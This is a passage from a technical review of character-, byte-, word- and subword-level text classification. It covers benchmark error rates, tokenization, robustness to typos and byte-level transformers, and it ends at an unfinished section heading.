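The word-level model's disadvantage is its size: the full model has 184 million weights, while Johnson and Zhang give 4.6 million for the character-level network. But the 4.6 million covers only the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers add about 12.6 million, so the ratio is closer to 11 to 1 than 40 to 1. The word-level model still runs quickly because most of its weights belong to its large vocabularies, and any one review uses only a few of those weights.

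A year later, Johnson and Zhang (2017), in *Deep Pyramid Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, extended the word-level CNN to 15 layers with shortcut connections. The error rate fell to 30.58% on Yelp full, 34.81% on Amazon full and 3.32% on Amazon polarity. These results show that extra layers can help word-level networks, at least on large datasets and with a suitable design, although Le and colleagues had found that they didn't. On AG News, the smallest dataset, the deeper network did slightly worse than the shallow one, with an error rate of 6.87% according to the leaderboard in NLP-progress' *Text classification*.

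### 473 models in four languages

In every comparison so far, the word-level and character-level models also differed in depth, training method or the amount of text they received. Zhang and LeCun (2017), in *Which Encoding is the Best for Text Classification*, tried to change only the input. They trained 473 models on 14 datasets of reviews and news in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Two of the datasets mixed all four languages.

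The large version of one convolutional network had a lower error rate with characters than with words on all 14 datasets. The network takes 512 characters, 512 bytes or 512 words as input, and everything after the embedding table is the same for each, with ten convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. On NYTimes, where the task is to assign the first paragraph of a *New York Times* article to one of seven topics, the network misclassified 14.12% of articles with characters and 17.63% with words, a difference of about 3,700 articles out of 105,000.

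By contrast, fastText was more accurate on English text with words than with characters. On NYTimes, its error rate was 11.84% with single words and word pairs, lower than both networks, and 12.72% with runs of up to five characters. With word n-grams, fastText also had the lowest error rate of any model in the study on the two other English datasets, Amazon full and Amazon polarity.

These findings are compatible. The first is about the effect of switching one particular network's input from words to characters, while the second is about how well a classifier can do with words when its design suits them.

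This network probably suited characters better. It halves the length of its input five times, reducing 512 positions to 16. An average AG News item fills about seven of those 16 positions when read as characters but fewer than two when read as words, and the rest hold padding.

The word-level network also did badly on the texts it had trained on. Its training error on NYTimes was 15.83%, against 12.75% for the character-level network and 3.53% for fastText with word pairs. fastText had memorised some of its training texts, but it also had the lowest test error, so the words contained useful information that the word-level network hadn't learned to use. One likely reason is that its embedding table had about 51 million randomly initialised numbers, and many of its 200,000 words are rare.

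The study used the same versions of Amazon full and Amazon polarity as the earlier papers, so results on these datasets can also be compared. The 2017 word-level network had error rates of 44.26% on Amazon full and 7.92% on Amazon polarity. Johnson and Zhang's shallow CNN, which also takes words as input, had error rates of 36.24% and 3.79%, so the 2017 network made more than twice as many mistakes on Amazon polarity.

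Zhang and LeCun wrote that they had designed their networks for a fair comparison between inputs, not for the best performance, and that fastText was the only model fast enough for them to tune. But using the same network for both inputs isn't necessarily fair if it suits one better than the other. The same problem probably affects the 2015 results, because Zhang and colleagues gave their word-level CNNs the same number and size of layers as their character-level ones. Johnson and Zhang noted in 2017 that simply replacing characters with words in that design had reduced accuracy.

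### Why the answer differs for Chinese, Japanese and Korean

Nine of the 14 datasets are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean alone, and character n-grams gave fastText its lowest error rate on eight of them. On the ninth, a set of Japanese reviews, word n-grams in Latin letters had an error rate 0.01 points lower. Character n-grams never led ordinary word n-grams by more than about half a point.

Five letters of English cover about one word, so a character n-gram can rarely represent a phrase like "never again", but five Chinese characters often cover two or three words. Chinese and Japanese also don't put spaces between words, so a word-level model depends on a program that estimates where each word ends. A character-level model avoids that program's mistakes.

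fastText wasn't always the best choice here. On star ratings from a Korean shopping site, its lowest error rate was 38.58%, while the large character-level network got 32.29%. This is one of the largest wins for a character-level network anywhere in the study.

The Sogou results in the table are for Chinese articles spelled in Latin letters. This spelling loses information, because more than 6,000 common Chinese characters share only about 400 syllables (not counting tones). Huang (2016), in *Character-level Convolutional Network for Text Classification Applied to Chinese Corpus*, trained small CNNs on a new collection of Sogou articles, using both Chinese characters and Latin letters. The best network for Chinese characters had an error rate of 5.47%, and the best one for Latin letters had 8.5%. Those two networks had different depths, but when both had three convolutional layers, the error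 rate was still lower for Chinese characters (6.88%) than for Latin letters (8.5%).

Zhang and LeCun found the same on Chinese news from the website Ifeng, where a byte-level network misclassified 16.70% of articles in the original text and 18.92% in the romanized version. The Sogou column therefore probably underestimates how well a character-level model can classify Chinese.

### Where the scores stand now

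Newer models have slightly lower error rates on these datasets. On AG News, NLP-progress lists error rates of 5.01% for ULMFiT in 2018 and 4.49% for XLNet in 2019, compared with 6.57% for the shallow word-level CNN. Both newer models were trained on large amounts of other text before they were trained on the news items.

Results from 2026 are in the same range. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), RoBERTa had an error rate of 5.35% on AG News, and BERT had an error rate of 0.67% on DBpedia. Each model made only one pass through the training data, and the error rates come from validation texts instead of the usual test set.

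Large language models can now do some of these tasks without any labelled training examples. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a model from Alibaba, misclassified 2.2% of Amazon polarity reviews this way, and 2.0% with a few examples in its prompt. Both rates are lower than the 3.32% from 2017, but the test used only 500 reviews, so they represent 11 and 10 mistakes, and the difference from 3.32% could be chance. The reviews have also been public for years, and the model may have seen them during training. On a newer sentiment task with less risk of this, simpler methods scored higher than the language model.

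On AG News, the same model got 11.0% of articles wrong without training examples, while a naive Bayes classifier, a much older and simpler method, got 10.9% wrong after training on labelled articles.

Error rates are hard to compare across papers because they can differ even for the same model. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* reports an error rate of 9.4% on AG News for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, while *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports 5.7%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the 2.1-point gap between characters and words in 2016. Most of the recent models also use subword tokens, so their scores don't help much in deciding between characters and words.

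### How much do wrong labels matter?

The labels come from information already attached to these texts, such as the stars a reviewer gave, the section of a news site or the category in which someone asked a question. Nobody read the texts to decide on the right label, so some labels will be wrong and others are debatable. Conneau and colleagues called some of the tasks very ambiguous, especially fine-grained sentiment. One of their examples is an Amazon review by someone who loves a show, complains that the DVD has only eight of its 14 episodes, and still finds it somewhat enjoyable. The reviewer gave it three stars, but four would have been just as reasonable.

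For tasks with two labels, it's possible to work out how much random mistakes would matter. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the test labels is wrong, and a model's true error rate is $e$. The model loses a point when it is right and the label is wrong, and gains one when both are wrong. Its measured error rate is then

$$\rho(1-e) + (1-\rho)e = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)e$$

If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 2%, and a model with a true error rate of 3% has a measured error rate of 4.88%. The wrong labels raise every model's measured error rate, but they reduce the gap between these two models by only 4%, from 3 to 2.88 percentage points.

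The formula also limits the share of labels that can be wrong, because a measured error rate can't be lower than $\rho$. Johnson and Zhang's 2017 network had an error rate of 3.32% on Amazon polarity, so if the label mistakes are random, no more than about 3.3% of the labels can be wrong. That would reduce the gap between two models by less than 7%. The 2015 lead for character-level models on that dataset was 0.58 points and would have been at most 0.62 with perfect labels, so random label mistakes had very little effect on which type of model scored higher.

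Star ratings are harder to judge because reviewers' mistakes aren't random. Reviewers confuse three stars with four far more often than with one, and a model can learn the habits of a particular site's reviewers. Error rates on Amazon full have stayed above 30%, and it isn't clear how much any model could reduce them.

Wrong labels matter most when the best models are already close to the maximum possible accuracy. XLNet's 4.49% error rate on AG News amounts to 341 of the 7,600 test articles, only 40 fewer than ULMFiT's. If a few dozen test articles have debatable labels, that difference may not mean anything. AG News can still show that a new character-level model with a 9% error rate is worse than a word-level CNN from 2016, but it can't reliably rank two models that both get about 5% wrong.

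## Why can spelling improve a classifier's accuracy?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why a classifier might do better with letters than with words, even though a single letter means almost nothing. A character-level model can use words that a vocabulary leaves out, connect related forms such as "refund" and "refunded", and recognise misspelled words. It doesn't need a program to find word boundaries in Chinese, and it receives punctuation that some word-level models discard. There is good evidence for some of these reasons and almost none for others.

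### Words missing from the vocabulary

When a word is missing from the vocabulary, the value of having its letters depends on how much that word matters to the label.

Words missing from a model's vocabulary usually matter little for sentiment. A vocabulary of 30,000 words leaves out only about 2% of the text in the Amazon polarity reviews, and reviewers tend to express their opinion more than once. If a review contains three words that each show it is negative, and each has an independent 2% chance of being unknown, the model misses all three in 0.02³ of such reviews, or eight in a million. The chance that such a word is unknown is probably below 2%, because words like "awful" are common.

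Names are different. In the question "Where was Barack Obama born?", only the name identifies the person.

Spelling can help a classifier handle words that weren't in its training data. *Character-Level Question Answering with Attention* (Golub and He, 2016) compares word-level and character-level versions of a system that answers questions from a database. For each question, the system chooses an entity (such as Barack Obama) and a predicate (such as place of birth). Both versions were trained on the same 76,000 questions. Only 24% of the distinct words in the test entities' names had appeared in training, compared with 86% of the predicates. When the correct entity was mixed with 200 random ones, the character-level version chose correctly 96.6% of the time and the word-level version 45.5%. For predicates, the figures were 80.0% and 78.8%. The word-level version fell far behind only on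 entities, where most of the words were new.

The test's design accounts for much of the gap, though. A name in a question usually resembles the matching name in the database, while the names of 200 random entities rarely do, so a network can do well just by matching spellings. In the full task, where the candidates were entities whose names already appeared in the question, the character-level version got both parts right for 70.9% of questions and the word-level version for 53.9%. An earlier word-level system with a different design got 62.7% after training on 26 million examples, most of them paraphrases or automatically generated questions, so more data can probably close part of the gap.

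In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a test closer to ordinary classification. They trained three types of classifier, changing only how they converted each word to numbers. One method looked words up in a fixed vocabulary, and another encoded the first 16 characters of each word, so no word was unknown. On Amazon reviews in six languages, with 35% of words missing from the vocabulary, the lookup method averaged 92.8% accuracy and the spelling method 92.2%.

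Another of their datasets has texts in 51 languages that average only six words, so each unknown word matters more. Spelling raised a small transformer's accuracy from 70.6% to 78.1% but lowered a CNN's from 70.4% to 59.8%. The letters of an unknown word only help if the rest of the network can learn to use them.

### Stems and endings

A word-level model treats "refund", "refunds" and "refunded" as unrelated entries and has to learn about each one separately. A character-level filter that responds to "refund" responds to all three. This advantage should matter more in languages that build many forms from one stem, such as Korean.

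In *KOMBO*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) pretrained a Korean version of BERT nine times, changing only the input units. A Korean character is a block of two or three letters that represents a syllable, so they could test letters and characters separately. The table shows accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Input level | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Word | 74.2% |
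| Morpheme (stems and endings) | 87.4% |
| Subword token | 88.9% |
| Character (syllable) | 88.9% |
| Letter | 87.8% |

Splitting Korean words into stems and endings added 13 points. Splitting further into characters added only 1.5, and letters did slightly worse than characters. A model evidently needs access to the parts of Korean words, but subword tokens provide this nearly as well as characters. The experiment can't fully separate the benefit of sharing stems from that of having fewer unknown words, because splitting a new combination of a known stem and a known ending leaves only known parts.

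Some Korean endings change only one letter inside a syllable. For example, 차다 ("to be cold") becomes 찬 ("cold", before a noun). Kim and colleagues designed a model that combines the letters of each syllable. In one example sentence, it gave 차 and 찬 a similarity of 0.68, while the character-level model gave them 0.21. This result fits the expected mechanism, but one sentence isn't enough to measure how much accuracy it adds.

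The evidence from English is weaker. *TokSuite* compares 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Changing the forms of words in English questions reduced the byte-level model's accuracy by 27% of its original value, compared with an average of 24% across all the models. The benchmark starts from only 40 general questions, so the difference may be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that using bytes helps with English word forms.

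### Typos and informal spelling

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their 2015 character-level networks did best, relative to word-level networks, on less carefully written text such as Amazon reviews. They suspected an advantage on user-written text, but acknowledged that their experiments gave no explicit evidence that the networks recognised misspellings or emoticons. The Amazon datasets were also the largest of the eight, so dataset size could explain the same pattern. A better test is to add typos to the test texts and change nothing else.

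Typos can greatly reduce a subword model's accuracy. *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* (2023) reports that BERT's accuracy on SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews, fell from 93% to 66% with keyboard typos, 71% with swapped letters and 63% with repeated letters. On AG News, it fell only from 95% to 88% with keyboard typos and 89% with swaps. The drop was probably smaller because a news item has enough other words to reveal its topic, while the sentiment of a short review passage may depend on a single word like "dreadful".

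Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared BERT with PIXEL, which reads text as an image and so has no vocabulary. They added typos with a program from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) that imitates mistakes such as hitting a neighbouring key. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its original accuracy on SST-2 and PIXEL lost 3.5%. The typos also made BERT's token sequences 30% longer, because familiar words broke into several pieces. On clean text, however, PIXEL was less accurate, with 85.9% against BERT's 92.3% in another SST-2 experiment in the same paper. If those accuracies also apply to the typo experiment, a 40% typo rate would leave PIXEL at about 83% and BERT at about 73%.

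PIXEL isn't a character-level model, but Kim and colleagues also tested their Korean models on text with typos. The table gives accuracy at a 40% typo rate on a task with three labels, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last row shows the model that combines letters into syllables.

| Input | Clean | Wrong letter | Extra letter | Swapped letters | Missing letter |
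|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword token | 73.3% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Character (syllable) | 72.6% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Letter | 64.7% | 61.4% | 60.5% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Letters combined into syllables | 73.8% | 68.1% | 67.7% | 54.5% | 54.9% |

Character inputs were more accurate than subword tokens when letters were wrong or added, but not when letters were swapped or missing. The plain letter model lost the least accuracy with wrong letters, 3.4 points, but still ended up slightly below the subword model because its accuracy on clean text was much lower.

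Smaller units don't always resist typos better. Bursztein and colleagues found that whole-word lookup was more robust to random typos than two subword methods. This may be because a misspelled word disappears from a word-level model's input, whereas a subword model receives fragments that may point towards the wrong label.

In the same study, subword tokens stayed competitive with the plain spelling code until about 60% of words contained a random typo. The full method adds a small network trained to give a misspelled word nearly the same vector as the correct one, which improved resistance to typos by up to 15% over the plain code. So part of the benefit came from training on misspellings, not just from having the letters.

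In a test with common human misspellings on AG News, the spelling-based methods had a clear advantage only when more than 30% of words were misspelled. Bursztein and colleagues cite typo rates of 16% to 19% for search queries, which people type quickly and seldom check. Ordinary reviews and news articles probably have fewer typos, so I expect the gain in accuracy on them to be small.

Results for newer language models also depend on the type of error. In *TokSuite*, English spelling and grammar mistakes reduced the byte-level model's accuracy by 4%, the smallest drop of any model, compared with an average of 11%. With a broader mix of noise, including typos, scanning errors and spacing mistakes, the byte-level model lost 14%, close to the average of 15%. According to *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), larger language models keep more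 of their accuracy when a text contains typos, but they still lose some.

Deliberate misspellings may be less of a problem for word-level models. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes earlier work in which whole-word embeddings and embeddings built partly from character n-grams both handled stretched spellings such as "sooorry" well. A word-level vocabulary can include "sooorry" if enough people write it.

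### Languages without spaces

A word-level model of Chinese relies on a segmentation program to find the words, but even experts disagree about where words begin and end. *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Yao Ming reaches the final", which one standard dataset splits into three words and another into five.

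Segmentation can also hide connections between related words. In one of their examples, the segmentation program treats 利息费用 ("interest expense") as a single word, so a word-level model fails to match it with 利息 ("interest") in another sentence. A character-level model receives the characters 利 and 息 in both sentences.

Meng and colleagues trained and tuned word-level and character-level LSTMs on five Chinese classification datasets. The character-level models were more accurate on four, by 0.16 to 1.09 points, and the word-level model was more accurate on the fifth, by 0.05. The gap was larger when the models were tested on a different topic from the one they were trained on. After training on restaurant reviews, the character-level model classified 83.3% of product reviews correctly and the word-level model 81.3%. About 12% of the product reviews contained a word outside the word-level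 model's vocabulary, whereas only 0.6% contained a character outside the character-level model's vocabulary.

Word-level models could do worse because of wrong word boundaries or because of rare words. Meng and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a related task, predicting the next word. They kept the segmentation program but built each word's representation from its characters instead of looking it up. The word-level model had a perplexity (the usual measure for this task, where lower is better) of 182.1, compared with 170.9 for the character-level model and 171.6 for the model that built segmented words from characters. The word-level model therefore did worse almost entirely because it had a separate entry for every word, not because of the word boundaries.

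They also removed every sentence with an unknown word from the training and test data, and the gap between the word-level and character-level models narrowed. This fits the same explanation, but it isn't a clean test because the character-level model got worse as it lost training data, which also narrowed the gap.

Results for linear models also suggest that imperfect segmentation does limited damage. On seven of Zhang and LeCun's nine Chinese, Japanese and Korean datasets, the best word-level linear model had a lower error rate than the best character-level one. On the other two, the character-level model's error rate was lower by 0.12 and 0.02 points.

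### Punctuation, capitals and emoticons

Some word-level models discard punctuation and convert all text to lower case. This removes the difference between "great" and "GREAT!!!", and can delete an emoticon such as ":(". A character-level model can keep capitals and punctuation, although the 2015 network could not represent emoji.

Zhang and colleagues tested capital letters by training the same network with and without them. Without thesaurus training, keeping capitals helped the large network on five of the eight datasets. Keeping them reduced the error rate on AG News from 12.82% to 9.85%, possibly because capitals mark names in news. But it raised the error rate from 4.88% to 8.80% on the romanised Chinese articles and from 5.51% to 5.78% on Amazon polarity.

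They didn't run an equivalent test for punctuation or emoticons, though it would be simple to delete these from the texts, retrain the network and compare the error rates. Any benefit from them wouldn't necessarily be an advantage of character-level input, because a word-level vocabulary can also include "!!!" and ":(".

### Why letters need more data

Suppose five training reviews contain the word "dreadful", and all five are negative. A word-level linear model's vocabulary separates words before training begins, so the model can raise the weight for "dreadful" without affecting reviews that don't contain it. A character-level network has to adjust filters that also respond to parts of "grateful" and "wonderful", so it needs enough labelled examples of all three words to learn which differences in spelling matter.

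Word-level models also have a data problem, because many words are rare. In the Chinese Treebank, a standard collection of Chinese text, 49% of the distinct words occur only once. Meng and colleagues got their best results on one dataset by keeping 1,355 words or 1,432 characters, with typical frequencies of 83 and 72 respectively, so a model may need to see a word or character dozens of times to learn it well. English letters recur constantly but carry almost no meaning alone. Chinese characters also recur a lot, and they often have a meaning, which helps explain why they can work with less data than English letters.

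Tang and colleagues tested a similar effect by giving BERT and PIXEL more labelled examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 examples of SST-2 improved BERT's accuracy by 2 points and PIXEL's by 12. Both models fitted even the smallest training sets almost perfectly, so PIXEL's problem was applying what it had learned to new sentences. The two models were also pretrained differently, so PIXEL's lack of a vocabulary may not account for the whole difference.

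The Korean letter models show that built-in structure can replace some of this learning. On the sentence-pair task, the model that combines letters into syllables was 9 points more accurate than the plain letter model. The combining step accounts for only part of that gain, since a version with the other changes but without this step was still 71.7% accurate, about 2 points below the full model.

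Golub and He's character-level network needed only 76,000 questions, but its task was unusually well suited to character-level input. The name in the question and the name in the database have similar spellings, so the network could learn a general way to match them and apply it to new names. In sentiment classification, the spelling of "dreadful" doesn't connect it to the label "negative", so a network without pretraining can learn that connection only from labelled reviews.

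## Do byte-level transformers classify better than subword ones?

A network can learn what "dreadful" means through pretraining, before it receives any labelled reviews. A developer first trains the network to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text in a huge amount of ordinary writing, then trains it further on the labelled documents, which is called fine-tuning. This became the usual way to build a text classifier after BERT appeared in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a type of network in which each position in a text can use information directly from every other position.

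A classifier fine-tuned from a pretrained model uses that model's input level. BERT's embedding table has one row for each WordPiece token, so a classifier built on BERT has to use WordPiece tokens. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues wrote in *Bolmo* at the end of 2025 that every leading language model still used subword tokens. Bytes are now the main alternative. Most comparisons between the two measure text prediction or question answering, and the few that test classification show no consistent advantage for bytes.

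### How a subword vocabulary grows

Suppose a BPE tokenizer's training text consists of "never" five times, "very" four times, "ever" three times and "her" twice. The vocabulary starts with the six letters e, h, n, r, v and y, and each step merges the most frequent adjacent pair.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | "never" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 14 | n, e, v, er |
| 2 | v + er | 12 | n, e, ver |
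| 3 | e + ver | 8 | n, ever |
| 4 | n + ever | 5 | never |

The vocabulary now has ten entries. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "every" becomes "ever" and "y". The misspelling "nevr" contains none of the merged pairs and stays as four separate letters. Real vocabularies come from tens of thousands of merges. Another method, Unigram, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes those that help least in accounting for the training text.

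A text is between four and five times longer in bytes than in subword tokens. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token on English web text with the Llama 3 tokenizer. At that rate, an average AG News item of 219 characters is about 46 tokens long. Most of a transformer's computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, but attention compares every position with every other. For this item, that means about 48,000 pairs with bytes, 23 times as many as the 2,100 with tokens.

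The ratio also depends on the script, because UTF-8 uses up to four bytes for a character. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) compares 16 ways of turning Chinese, Korean, Georgian and Tamil text into bytes, and recommends choosing the encoding deliberately instead of always using UTF-8.

### CANINE and ByT5

In 2021, researchers at Google introduced two pretrained transformers that take unsegmented text. CANINE takes characters and shortens the sequence before passing it to a deep transformer. ByT5 takes bytes and is otherwise similar to T5, an earlier Google model that uses subword tokens.

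Neither CANINE nor ByT5 classified film review passages better than BERT. *Kathleen* (Fountzoulas, 2026) lists accuracies on SST-2 of 85.8% for CANINE, about 92% for the small version of ByT5 and 93.0% for BERT. BERT was also the smallest of these models, with 110 million weights against 132 million for CANINE and 300 million for ByT5. This version of CANINE still needed a tokenizer for pretraining, because its task was to predict subword tokens.

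### Models that group bytes themselves

Later designs shorten the sequence inside the model. A small network groups the bytes into patches, a large transformer processes the patches, and another small network uses the results to predict bytes. The large transformer does most of the computation, so longer patches reduce the total computation.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from 2024, uses a separate small language model to decide where a patch starts. This model gives a probability $p_i$ to each possible next byte, and BLT measures how uncertain the prediction is by its entropy:

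$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits if the next byte is certain, 1 bit if two bytes are equally likely and 3 bits if eight are. After "neve" the next letter is almost certainly "r", so entropy is low. After "never" and a space, many letters are possible, so entropy is high and a new patch is likely to start there.

H-Net, from 2025, learns where to place boundaries as part of its main training, by comparing the representations of neighbouring bytes. Bolmo, which Minixhofer and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, uses a similar comparison but includes the byte that comes next. Its boundary score after byte $t$ is

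$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(W_q e_{t+1},\, W_k e_t)\right)$$

where $e_t$ and $e_{t+1}$ represent the two bytes, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are tables of learned weights. The cosine is 1 when the two resulting vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, and a cosine of −0.6 gives 0.8. Bolmo places a boundary wherever the score is above a threshold.

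The next byte matters because subword tokenizers also use it to place token boundaries. A tokenizer might end a token after "never" in "never again" but keep "nevertheless" whole. The first five letters are the same in both cases, but Bolmo can use the next byte, a space or a "t", to distinguish them.

Minixhofer and colleagues built Bolmo from Olmo 3, an existing subword model with 7 billion weights, and kept its large transformer. They first trained the new byte-level parts to imitate Olmo 3's tokenizer and predictions, then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of the tokens used in typical pretraining. The table shows average scores in percent.

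| Type of test | Olmo 3 (subword) | Bolmo (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and other character tasks | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Computer code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science subjects | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Other question answering | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Bolmo does much better on spelling, slightly better on code and worse on everything else. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training rather than the change from tokens to bytes.

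The spelling advantage comes partly from Bolmo's training data, which included 75 million tokens of exercises modelled on CUTE, a benchmark in which models spell words or insert, delete and swap letters. Bolmo still did better on character tasks than Olmo 3 when Olmo 3 had the same extra training. But byte-level models don't always beat subword ones. Among models with roughly a billion weights, two versions of H-Net scored 17.4% and 24.2% on CUTE, while the subword model OLMo 2 scored 27.5%.

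### Equal size or equal computation?

In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues reported that byte-level transformers do better than subword ones with the same number of weights, but worse than subword ones trained with the same amount of computation. They trained both kinds from scratch, with 200 million to 3 billion weights. Their byte-level models don't group bytes into patches, so every layer processes every byte.

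Two models of the same size can therefore have very different costs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each position in the text, leaving aside the attention step. The subword tokenizer in this study averages 4.56 bytes per token, so training the 1-billion-weight byte model on a given text takes about 4.2 times as many operations as training its subword counterpart. (The ratio is slightly below 4.56 because the subword model has more weights in its output layer.)

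Wang and colleagues measured how well the models predict text in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $B$ is the number of bytes in the text and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the byte or token $t_i$ that came next. Lower scores are better. A byte-level model that assigns each correct byte a probability of ½ scores 1 bit per byte, and a subword model that assigns each correct four-byte token a probability of 1/16 gets the same score.

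They used these results to fit a formula that predicts the score from the amount of computation and text. With a training budget of $10^{19}$ operations, the formula gives about 1.12 bits per byte for the best byte model and 1.07 for the best subword model. To make the best use of that budget, the byte model should also be smaller than the subword model and train on more text per weight.

Wang and colleagues compared the models at equal size on CUTE and on 21 groups of questions in which the model mostly ranks possible answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

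| Weights | CUTE, subword | CUTE, bytes | Questions, subword | Questions, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.89 | 99.19 | 46.73 | 47.54 |
| 400 million | 70.78 | 99.18 | 49.13 | 49.94 |
| 700 million | 73.04 | 99.52 | 51.11 | 52.67 |
| 1 billion | 76.44 | 99.56 | 52.78 | 54.27 |
| 3 billion | 80.83 | 99.93 | 56.80 | 58.59 |

The large difference on CUTE comes almost entirely from tasks that involve letters inside real words. At 3 billion weights, the subword model swapped letters correctly 18.0% of the time and the byte model 100%. On swapping whole words, the subword model scored 98.8% and the byte model 99.5%. The subword model also scored 89.5% on swapping letters in random strings, probably because its tokenizer splits those into very short pieces. Both models were fine-tuned on similar exercises. The differences in ability are real, but a classifier that sorts news or reviews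 hardly ever needs to swap letters.

The byte models led by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the questions, and at 3 billion weights they were ahead on 17 of the 21 groups. Extra computation can account for this lead. Wang and colleagues also trained subword models that pass each text through the same layers four times, which adds computation without adding weights. These models scored higher on the questions than the standard byte models at every size tested.

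In the main comparison, the byte models also had two training ingredients that the subword models lacked. One is token superposition, used for the first 30% of training. Each input position holds the average of four neighbouring embeddings, and the model predicts which four bytes come next but not their order. The rest of training is ordinary, so the model covers 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as much text in the same number of training positions. Wang and colleagues matched the amount of text for ordinary training only, so the byte models may have seen more text than the subword models.

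The other component is a set of hash embeddings, which BLT also uses. The model adds information to each byte by looking up the last five, six, seven and eight bytes in separate tables. At the final "r" of "never" in our example review, it looks up "never", then the same word with the space before it, then with the comma, then with the "e" of "service". Table entries like these can work much like words, even though the model has no word list. As in fastText, unrelated strings sometimes share a slot.

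In the experiments with fixed computation, Wang and colleagues tested both ingredients on both kinds of model, and the byte models improved more than the subword models. At $10^{19}$ operations, the fitted formula gives the byte model 1.15 bits per byte without the ingredients and 1.12 with them. The subword model goes from 1.07 to 1.06, so when it also gets the ingredients, its lead at equal computation is larger than in the main comparison.

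### What do subword tokens contribute?

Gigant and colleagues added the features of subword tokenization, one at a time, to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion weights. In each experiment, they measured how well the model predicted new text.

Processing more text during training made a large difference. In one experiment, the model summed every four bytes into one position for the first 50,000 training steps, so it processed four times as much text with the same computation. It then returned to single bytes and soon overtook a model that had used single bytes throughout. Token superposition works similarly, which helps explain why it was useful to Wang and colleagues.

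Information about token boundaries also helped. Marking the end of each token made prediction much easier, partly because end marks reveal information about the bytes that follow. An end mark after "never", for example, makes a space likely and rules out "nevertheless". Marking the start of each token reveals nothing about later bytes, but it still helped. A model trained with start marks also predicted text better when tested without them, so it had learned something useful about how text divides into units.

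Other features made less difference. Adding about 70 million weights in extra embedding tables helped slightly, and measuring the error per token instead of per byte changed almost nothing. Training the model to predict whole tokens made it worse.

Some of these benefits should matter less for classification. A classifier has the whole document before it chooses a label, so a hint about the next byte adds no information. Fitting more text into the same training budget should still help, because the classifier starts from what the pretrained model has learned.

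There is also a problem with bits per byte as a measure. Dividing by bytes is supposed to make models with different tokenizers comparable, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, showed in November 2026 that it doesn't put them on an equal footing. Take an untrained model that gives the same probability to each of the $V$ entries in its vocabulary. If the text has $B$ bytes and the tokenizer splits it into $N$ tokens, then

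$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B}\log_2 V$$

A model that guesses uniformly among 256 byte values scores 8 bits per byte. One that guesses uniformly among the 49,152 tokens that Wang and colleagues used, which average 4.56 bytes each, scores about 3.4. The subword model scores much better even though neither model has learned anything.

A trained model can also improve its score without making better decisions. Suppose one model gives "negative" a probability of 0.02 as the next word after a review and "positive" 0.01, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.2. If we compare only the two labels, both models choose "negative" with the same confidence. But if "negative" is correct, the first model's loss on that label is 5.6 bits and the second's is 1.3, because the second predicts more strongly that a label comes next. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this kind of difference explains most of the change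 in bits per byte between tokenizers. Across 85 models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, bits per byte correlated only weakly with benchmark scores, from −0.30 on a set of maths problems to +0.02 on a grammar test. If bits per byte were a useful measure, the correlation would be strongly negative, since lower values should go with higher scores.

Wang and colleagues found that subword tokens had an advantage in bits per byte at equal computation, but this may not carry over to classification. A smaller experiment from the same month adds some evidence from actual tasks. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained one byte-level and one subword model, each with about 350 million weights, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The computation differed by only about 2% because the byte-level model groups its input into patches of four bytes.

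The subword model was 5.2% better in bits per byte. It was also more accurate at recalling facts (16.5% against 7.0%) and at choosing the more sensible of two solutions to an everyday problem (61.4% against 58.9%). After fine-tuning on character tasks, such as counting or reversing letters, the byte-level model scored 53.7% against the subword model's 40.0%. The models tied on two other tests. Maliyawala and Lisal trained each model only once, and the models' embeddings started from different ranges of random values, so some of the gaps may not be due to the choice between bytes and tokens.

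### Tests on classification itself

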